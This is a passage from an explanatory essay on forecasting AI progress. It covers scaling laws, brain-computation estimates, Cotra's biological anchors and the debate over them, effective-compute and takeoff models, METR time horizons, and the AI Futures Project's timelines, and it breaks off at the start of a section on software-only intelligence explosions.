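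Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right half the time. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, it succeeds 59% of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), and showed that many sudden jumps disappear when researchers give partial credit. But a user who needs the whole answer still sees a jump, and must know how many steps the task takes in order to predict when it will happen.

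A lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) includes a proof that the less accurate model sometimes has the lower perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. This can happen because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. A model that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 99.9% sure has a loss of about 1.38, while one that is right 70% of the time and always 70% sure has a loss of 0.61.

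Laboratories now have enough data to compare loss with ability directly. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argued for using loss as a common measure of progress and released OpenAI's figures. On a fixed test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's, because OpenAI measured them on its own computer code.

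Two weeks later Jared Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with examples of the opposite in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reported that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, at 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 against 149. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 described nearly all of the training that mattered at the time, but they cover a smaller part of it now.

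Scaling laws also assume fixed methods and data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted OpenAI's 13 published losses and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year. With steady growth in compute, a fixed scaling law predicts a smooth, slowly flattening decline, so something must have changed, such as the methods, the data or the growth rate of compute. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the new rate and in nearly three years at the old one.

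## 2020 to 2022: forecasting from the brain's computation

Scaling laws can predict a model's loss, but not how much training compute it would need to match a person. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated, as Moravec had, how much computing power would be enough to run a program with a human brain's abilities. That same year his colleague Ajeya Cotra used his figure to estimate how much computation training such a program would take, and when someone could afford it.

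### How much computing power a brain's abilities need

The computing power needed depends on how closely the program has to copy the brain. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves like the original. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, quotes their estimates for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible. A simulation of the signals between neurons would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Adding the electrical behaviour inside each cell raises this to 10²², and adding the cell's chemistry raises it to 10²⁵.

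Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when $1 million would buy each amount of computing power. The dates run from 2019 for the simplest simulation to 2044 for the most detailed if prices follow the supercomputer trend, and from 2042 to 2087 if they follow the trend for ordinary computers. The choice of price trend moved the date by 23 to 43 years, about as much as a ten-millionfold difference in the computing power required.

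An emulation needs this much computation because its builders copy the brain's mechanisms without knowing which ones matter. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith instead asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to do any mental task that a brain can do. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

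Carlsmith put most weight on what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of modelling the signals between cells. Neurons signal with electrical pulses called spikes, which cross to other neurons at synapses:

**10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s**

Carlsmith also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for computing whether each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires, which gives the same range. He thought learning would probably fit within that range too, and that the brain's other signals would add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise. Bostrom used the same kind of calculation in 1998 but assumed 100 signals per second at each synapse, at least a hundred times Carlsmith's rate.

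Carlsmith's functional method extends Moravec's retina calculation. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light, among other things. Neural networks that predict its output take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying by these factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain from Moravec's figure, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ from the neural networks. Carlsmith took the higher range as only weak evidence that his main estimate was too low, because these networks may do far more arithmetic than the retina's task requires.

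The limit method starts from the brain's energy use of 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at body temperature 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Turning this into a limit on FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits the brain erases for each useful operation. Carlsmith also looked briefly at a communication method, which estimates computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain.

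Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He stressed that the science was far from settled. At the time, a $10,000 graphics chip had a peak speed of about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them would have reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $100,000. If he was right, the hardware to run a human-level program was already cheap in 2020, but the program did not yet exist.

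### From brain estimates to dates

Grace had already calculated how much the dates depend on which estimate is used. In 2015, renting one FLOP/s for an hour cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars, and Grace expected the price to keep falling tenfold every four years. The table shows when renting enough computing power to match each estimate of the brain would cost $100 an hour, roughly the price of a skilled worker. The rows for Carlsmith apply the same prices to his later figures.

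| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year when it costs $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹³ | $1 | 2007 |
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10¹⁵ | $100 | 2015 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁷ | $10,000 | 2023 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, signals | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
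| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

Carlsmith's range covers only 16 years, while the whole table covers 48. Grace wrote that the date lay "somewhere in a half-century long haze" that had already begun.

These dates also depend on the price trend. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimated that prices had recently been falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, much slower than the long-run rate of tenfold every four years. At the slower pace, Carlsmith's high estimate would reach $100 an hour between 2035 and 2047 instead of in 2023. Using a different estimate of the brain's computation, AI Impacts calculated arrival dates for affordable human-level hardware ranging from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. It gave a 30% chance that such hardware already existed, 45% that it would arrive between then and 2040, and 25% that it would arrive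 later.

Grace pointed out that passing the threshold without incident would also be informative, because once everyone knew that computers had cheaply matched the brain, they could rule out the view that hardware is nearly all that matters. By Carlsmith's best guess, computers had already passed the threshold.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a system need not be AGI, because it could have that effect without matching people at everything. Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), so its view of the timing affected decisions. When Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020, she warned that the numbers were still "very much in flux".

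In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. For the training estimate, she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

Cotra's lowest estimate starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in its first 32 years. She multiplied this by 1,000 because machines learn far less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for example, had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years.

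The highest anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have done since they first evolved. Cotra took a nematode worm as the typical ancestor, with 10⁴ FLOP/s, and assumed that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, this gives:

**10⁴ FLOP/s × 10²¹ animals × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP**

Between these extremes, Cotra estimated the cost of training a neural network about as powerful as a brain:

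**training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points**

A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. Cotra set the first term at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she thought human designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones. Such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters if it resembled existing networks. She used scaling laws to estimate how many data points it would need.

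The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, was her largest source of uncertainty. It is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting text, a single word may be enough. For running a company, the results might take months to appear. Cotra divided the possibilities into short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium ones (up to 12 days) and long ones (up to 32 years). For a typical medium horizon of 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, her median works out as:

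**10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ data points ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP**

Most jobs mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Suppose 80% of the training data goes to skills that play out in about a second, 80% of the rest to skills that take ten times as long, and so on. Cotra calculated that the average horizon would then be 15 minutes. If the share were 20% instead of 80%, the average would be 4.4 years, and training would take about 150,000 times as much compute.

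The remaining anchor is the human genome, which holds only about 750 million bytes. A model might need just that many parameters, because evolution searched through compact genomes instead of whole brains. Cotra doubted this because it implied that a model the size of a small fraction of a mouse brain could learn to pick up new video games quickly after about $2.25 million of training, and nobody had managed that.

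Cotra also used the lack of transformative AI as evidence. In 2019 DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. If that much compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would presumably have built one. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and left a median of 10²⁸ FLOP.

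Finally, Cotra weighted each anchor by how likely it was to describe the true requirement. She reserved 10% for the possibility that even evolution's compute would not be enough. The weights came from judgement, and she acknowledged that others' intuitions might differ.

### From training compute to a probability for each year

Developers become able to afford a given training run as computing gets cheaper, budgets grow, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), Cotra expected the price of computing to halve about every 2.5 years and the compute requirement to halve every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

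A simplified version of the calculation shows how the pieces combine. Use Cotra's starting values for 2025, a budget of $1 billion and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and let the compute requirement halve every 2.5 years from then on. The budget reaches its limit around 2042 and afterwards grows only with the economy. By 2050, prices and requirements have each halved ten times, which is a factor of 1,024 for each:

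**$510 billion × 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × 1,024 ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP**

The anchors' medians are only central guesses, so suppose that each anchor has about a two-thirds chance of being right to within a factor of a thousand. Multiplying each weight by the chance that 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP is enough, and adding the results, gives the probability by 2050:

| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight | Chance that 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP is enough | Contribution |
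|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 99% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 93% | 19% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 73% | 7% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 61% | 18% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 19% | 3% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 3% | Under 1% |
| None of these | Higher | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | | 100% | | **52%** |

The same steps give an 8% chance by 2030, an 89% chance by 2100 and a median date of 2049. Cotra's full model gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The simplified version's figure for 2100 is higher partly because it leaves out her limits on algorithmic gains.

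Small changes to the inputs change the median a lot. If the compute requirement halves every year instead of every 2.5 years, the simplified model's median falls from 2049 to 2040. Moving the weight on medium horizons to short ones lowers it to 2042. One user of Cotra's spreadsheet recalled setting every parameter to their own view and getting a median of about 2030.

Uncertainty about the brain's computation also affects the forecast more than it did in Moravec's method. A model ten times as large takes about a hundred times the training compute, which delays the date in the simplified calculation by five to eight years. Estimates of the brain's computation from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s therefore give dates spread over 20 to 30 years for training, compared with 16 years in the table of rental prices.

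Some later corrections were small by comparison. Cotra assumed that data needs grow a little more slowly than model size, but the Chinchilla results of 2022 suggested that both should grow at the same rate. Scaling from GPT-3 to Cotra's brain-sized model would then require about four times as much data as Cotra assumed, which delays the forecast date by roughly two years.

### The revision of 2022

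In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the probability at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

She had three main reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner. She now set a lower bar for what counted as transformative. She thought short-horizon training might achieve more than she had assumed, which shifts weight towards the anchors that require less compute. And AI had progressed surprisingly fast. Possible regulation and the need for enormous investments were reasons to expect it later.

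A lower bar brings the date forward even if nothing else changes, so only part of the ten-year change reflected news about AI. The new probabilities also rise oddly, by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1 point a year in the following decade. Some slowdown makes sense if budgets hit a limit, but someone who reached 2040 without transformative AI would probably expect more than the 20% chance of it in the next ten years that these figures imply. Like the draft, the revised forecast is more a rough guide to Cotra's beliefs than a precise calculation.

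### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a long imaginary dialogue. In it, he argues first with Moravec in 1988 and eventually with Open Philanthropy in 2020, and gives both essentially the same answer.

Yudkowsky's central argument is that brains and machines use resources differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought that forecasting from the number of operations was no better, because the first AGI would use operations in a way that has little to do with how a brain or evolution uses them.

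Yudkowsky's argument is a good one against the lifetime and evolution anchors, which take a total amount of computation from biology and apply it to machines with few adjustments. It is weaker against the neural network anchors, because researchers had measured how a model's loss falls as training compute rises, and no such relationship connects intelligence to watts. But these scaling laws do not show how large a model must be to be transformative. Cotra based that size on the brain, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies to this step.

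He also argued that the date of AGI depends on how much hardware exists, how much researchers know, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a reliable graph. Cotra's model treats better algorithms as a steady halving of the compute required every few years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against the past. At that rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so 2006 methods should have been able to reproduce any 2021 result with 50 times the compute. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers, and extra compute would not have fixed that.

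Yudkowsky is right on this point. Cotra based her rate largely on how much compute image-recognition programs needed after 2012 to reach a fixed score. This measure can only cover tasks that older methods could already do. It misses inventions that make new tasks possible, and these mostly reduce the compute needed. Cotra's estimate was therefore more likely to be too high than too low, at least if training such a model would work.

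Yudkowsky suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Later models went well past GPT-4, but new training methods helped, so they are not a clean test of his guess.

His appeal to the record of past forecasts is less convincing. He presented Moravec's forecast as strong AI by about 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain. But Moravec's 1988 date for an affordable machine was 2020 to 2030, and Kurzweil's date for passing the Turing test was 2029. Those forecasts had not yet failed in 2021, although Moravec's 1976 estimate of ten years clearly had. None of these forecasters had included the compute needed for training, which was Cotra's main addition.

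Yudkowsky also cited the old complaint, which Vinge had tried to answer in 1993, that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 was exactly thirty years away. The coincidence proves little, but it is a reasonable ground for caution about a model whose median can move by a decade or two when its user changes a few uncertain inputs. Cotra's revision cut the wait to 18 years, which no longer fit the pattern.

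He advised discarding the estimate entirely and not expecting more than about two years' warning of AGI. That goes further than his arguments support. A method that is poor at finding the exact year can still rule out some years, and people who have to plan ahead will use some estimate of the timing even if they never write it down.

### Upper bounds

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. She had not claimed that developers would build transformative AI by training one brain-sized network. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised but still found the method useful for setting limits on timelines. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary for general readers on Cold Takes, he called it the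 most informative forecast he knew of.

The argument for a limit is that training one huge model is an unusually crude approach, so if it would work and someone could afford it by 2050, any cleverer approach would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky's objection that engineers will find cheaper methods would then support the limit. In his dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character asks him how an estimate can be both uninformative and predictably too late. He grants that there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He thinks the method provides very little information about timing, and he has other reasons for thinking its dates are too late.

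The limit depends on the assumption that the crude approach works, which Yudkowsky doubted. Cotra put an 80% probability on the long-horizon anchor's computation, or less, being enough with the methods of 2020, and 90% on the evolution anchor's computation or less. She pointed out that AlphaStar's training run used less computation than evolution did in one second, yet the program was far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. This is decent evidence that machine training can be much more efficient than evolution, though only for the kinds of skill that AlphaStar has.

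Even the evolution anchor may not be a true upper bound. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that Cotra counted only the computation in animals' nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating their environment, which takes far more computation than storing text or running a simple video game. This affects the other anchors less, because they assume training environments like those developers already use. Even as a true upper bound, the evolution anchor would not be very useful, because in the simplified calculation 10⁴¹ FLOP becomes affordable only around 2072.

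Other supporters valued the structure more than the dates. A review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines* compares the report's model to a climate model, which is better than extending a line through past temperatures because users can see and change each assumption. Someone who thinks that data will be the bottleneck can raise the requirement and slow its decline. This is an advantage over Moravec's single number, but it also means that two people can use the same model and disagree by decades, so the structure alone gives no reason to trust the model's median.

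The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute on Astral Codex Ten in 2022 and called the method a trick that "might or might not work". When he returned to it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he thought that Cotra had been right about scaling and the AI boom, and that most of the assumptions her critics had challenged had held up. But he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible, since most forecasts now fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Her date was too late, as Yudkowsky had predicted it would be. Karnofsky's reading allows for this error, because an upper limit can be right even when the event comes much sooner.

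## 2023 to 2026: models that combine compute, algorithms and automated research

Cotra's model used separate trends for chip prices, budgets and algorithms. Later forecasters usually combine the three into one quantity, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If better methods get the same result with a tenth of the operations, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. Several newer models also include a feedback loop that Cotra left out, in which AI does part of the research and so speeds up its own development.

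### Effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying their yearly rates for compute per dollar (1.5) and spending (2.5) by a factor of 3 for algorithms, which each year need a third as much compute as the year before for the same performance:

**1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year**

They round this down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy that can run today. The table shows how changing one factor at a time affects the unrounded forecast.

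| Change | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | Years to grow ten-billion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.25× | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 9.5 |
| Hardware stops getting cheaper | 7.5× | 6 × 10⁸ | 11.4 |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5× | 3 × 10⁶ | 15.3 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.75× | 5 × 10⁵ | 17.4 |
| Algorithms improve 6× a year | 22.5× | 3 × 10¹³ | 7.4 |

Cheaper hardware, the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated, now accounts for only about a sixth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The forecast date would be two years later if hardware stopped getting cheaper, and six years later if spending stopped growing.

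The last row is a realistic case, because the estimates of algorithmic progress that Genewein and colleagues cite range from threefold to sixfold a year. Over a decade, the high estimate compounds to about a thousand times the low one. In Bostrom's 1998 calculation, a thousandfold error shifted the date by 15 years at an 18-month doubling time. When effective compute grows elevenfold a year, the same error shifts it by less than three years.

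Even without growth in spending, Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At that minimum rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This forecast covers the price of abilities that AI already has, and they leave open how quickly new ones will come. If effective compute grows exponentially, ability will grow linearly if each equal step takes ten times the effective compute of the last, or exponentially if ability rises in proportion to effective compute.

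### The Direct Approach

To predict when AGI or something like it will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate how much effective compute it needs. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI based their estimate on scaling laws instead of the brain. In their Direct Approach (2023), a hypothetical judge reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. If even a good judge cannot tell after reading something as long as a scientific paper, the model can presumably write papers as well as a scientist.

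For a perfect judge, each token supplies, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the model's removable loss, which is the part of the loss that more training could still eliminate. That gives:

**tokens the judge must read = evidence needed ÷ removable loss per token**

Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, Chinchilla's loss is 1.94 per token, of which 1.69 is irreducible and 0.25 is removable. A judge needs 4.6 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 100) to be sure at odds of 100 to 1, so a perfect judge would recognise Chinchilla's writing after about 18 tokens. For a model to write a 10,000-token paper before the judge became that sure, the removable loss would have to fall to 0.00046. Under the same law, training such a model would take about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, slightly more than Cotra's evolution anchor.

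Human judges are much worse than perfect ones, so Barnett and Besiroglu added a factor for how many more tokens a person needs than a perfect judge does. If the factor is 100, the requirement drops from 3 × 10⁴¹ to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With the corrected exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, it drops to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A tenfold change in the factor shifts the requirement by about a millionfold, or roughly six years of growth in effective compute. The factor matters more than any of the trends, but nobody has measured it well.

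Barnett and Besiroglu then projected hardware, spending and algorithms forward to get a probability for each year. They treated the requirement as an upper bound because a model may be able to do a scientist's job with less compute than it would need to imitate everything about how scientists write. That seems right, since a method based only on loss leaves out the abilities that models gain from reinforcement learning.

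### Adding research and the economy

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how quickly AI would go from useful to fully capable. Like Cotra, he started with an estimate of the compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task, about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He then guessed that training an AI able to do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would take about 10,000 times less compute.

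Between those two levels, AI takes over a growing share of the work, including chip design and algorithm improvement. Its usefulness also attracts more investment. Effective compute therefore grows at an increasing rate even before AI can do every task, although the tasks left to people slow progress somewhat. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take four years. Davidson's median estimate was about three years, and he gave roughly a one-in-four chance that it would take less than one.

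The answer depends largely on the size of the gap, for which there is little evidence. Davidson estimated it from comparisons such as animal brains of different sizes and how AI had improved with scale in narrower fields. If the gap is only a hundredfold, crossing it takes two years even without any contribution from AI.

Epoch AI's GATE (2025) combines a similar model with a model of the economy. Effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and investors put part of that output into more chips and research. Genewein and colleagues take spending as an input, but GATE calculates it from the profits investors expect. It projects investment, wages and economic growth as well as automation.

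Under GATE's standard settings, the optimal investment in AI is many times what companies actually spend. Companies may be investing far too little, or the gap may arise because the simulated investors in the basic version know how much compute full automation needs, while real investors don't. That compute requirement is an input to GATE, so the model cannot settle the question that divided Cotra and Yudkowsky. It is more useful for showing how fast spending could grow if the requirement were known.

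### METR's time horizon

Forecasters who wanted a more direct measure of progress than training compute turned to the time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes, which is usually several times shorter.

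METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR hires professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to the AI six times and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

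The METR time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The forum post *METR time horizons* puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year (a doubling roughly every three and a half months), up from threefold before 2024. The post forecasts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training budgets, because companies can raise that share quickly only while it is small.

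*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how the trend overtook Cotra's forecast. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she guessed that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. A one-year task, counted as 2,000 working hours, is 7.4 doublings away from 12 hours. The horizon would reach that length in mid-2028 if it doubled every four months, and in mid-2030 if it doubled every seven.

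Such dates rest on measurements that have become much less certain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three doublings. METR has few tasks that long and had to estimate the human time for many of them. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the rest of its title.

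The doubling time of METR's time horizon trend is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and they rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis counted failed human attempts. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but it shifts the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts that date by about five months.

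Even when the slope is steady, some doublings can be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the rapid growth while models were passing through that range, but it cannot explain the jump from 5 hours to 12.

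The bigger problem is applying the horizon to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

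If AI time horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, forecasts based on the benchmark would be five doublings too early, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the error larger. Part of the growth might come from researchers giving agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Either way, a benchmark horizon of one year would not mean that an AI could replace an engineer for a year.

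### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built its main model on these horizons. The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year at the time, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

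The model, which the group rebuilt in December 2025, first projects effective compute. It then uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much is needed for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments the company can run. "Research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment contributes. The resulting progress improves the AI's coding and research taste, which feed back into the next round of experiments.

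The December version put full automation of coding about three years later than its predecessor, mainly because it projected a smaller speedup of research from AI in the meantime. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and had cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

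Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour, eleven doublings short of a working year. If the horizon simply kept doubling every four months, it would reach a working year in October 2029. The forecasting model gives mid-2028 from the same inputs because it also assumes that later doublings get easier and that AI speeds up the research.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the usual reason to expect doublings in task length to get easier. An AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks lasting weeks should be able to handle tasks lasting months. A reader objected that people do not work like this, since a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks is not necessarily ready to run a project lasting years. This objection is serious because months-long projects involve decisions that never come up in shorter ones.

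By August the group had concluded that nobody could say which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

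**waiting time = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))**

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and give a date of May 2028.

The formula is the one Bostrom used for hardware, with programmers' speed in place of operations per second, and its starting value is a similar weakness. In surveys, Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4. A METR experiment measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the forecast date to May 2029.

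Three people using the same model still disagreed widely in August 2026:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their early dates are close together, but their late dates are 40 years apart. If progress stays on trend, coding automation comes soon and the choice of parameters makes little difference. The forecasts differ on what happens if something breaks the trend. Sarma and colleagues complain that no one has independently validated influential compute-based models. The agreement between the group's methods isn't independent validation, because the same people chose the inputs.

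### A software-only intelligence explosion

In most of these models, much of the growth comes from new chips, but a software-only intelligence explosion would not need them. AI systems doing research would improve the algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and progress would accelerate on fixed hardware. Hardware growth would then mainly affect when the process starts.

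Whether progress would accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, usually written *r*. This is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, then:

**time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2**

The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work, which is divided by 2 because twice as many researchers do it. This is Yudkowsky's 1996 series with his constant amount of work replaced by a quantity that people can try to measure. The table assumes the first doubling takes two months.

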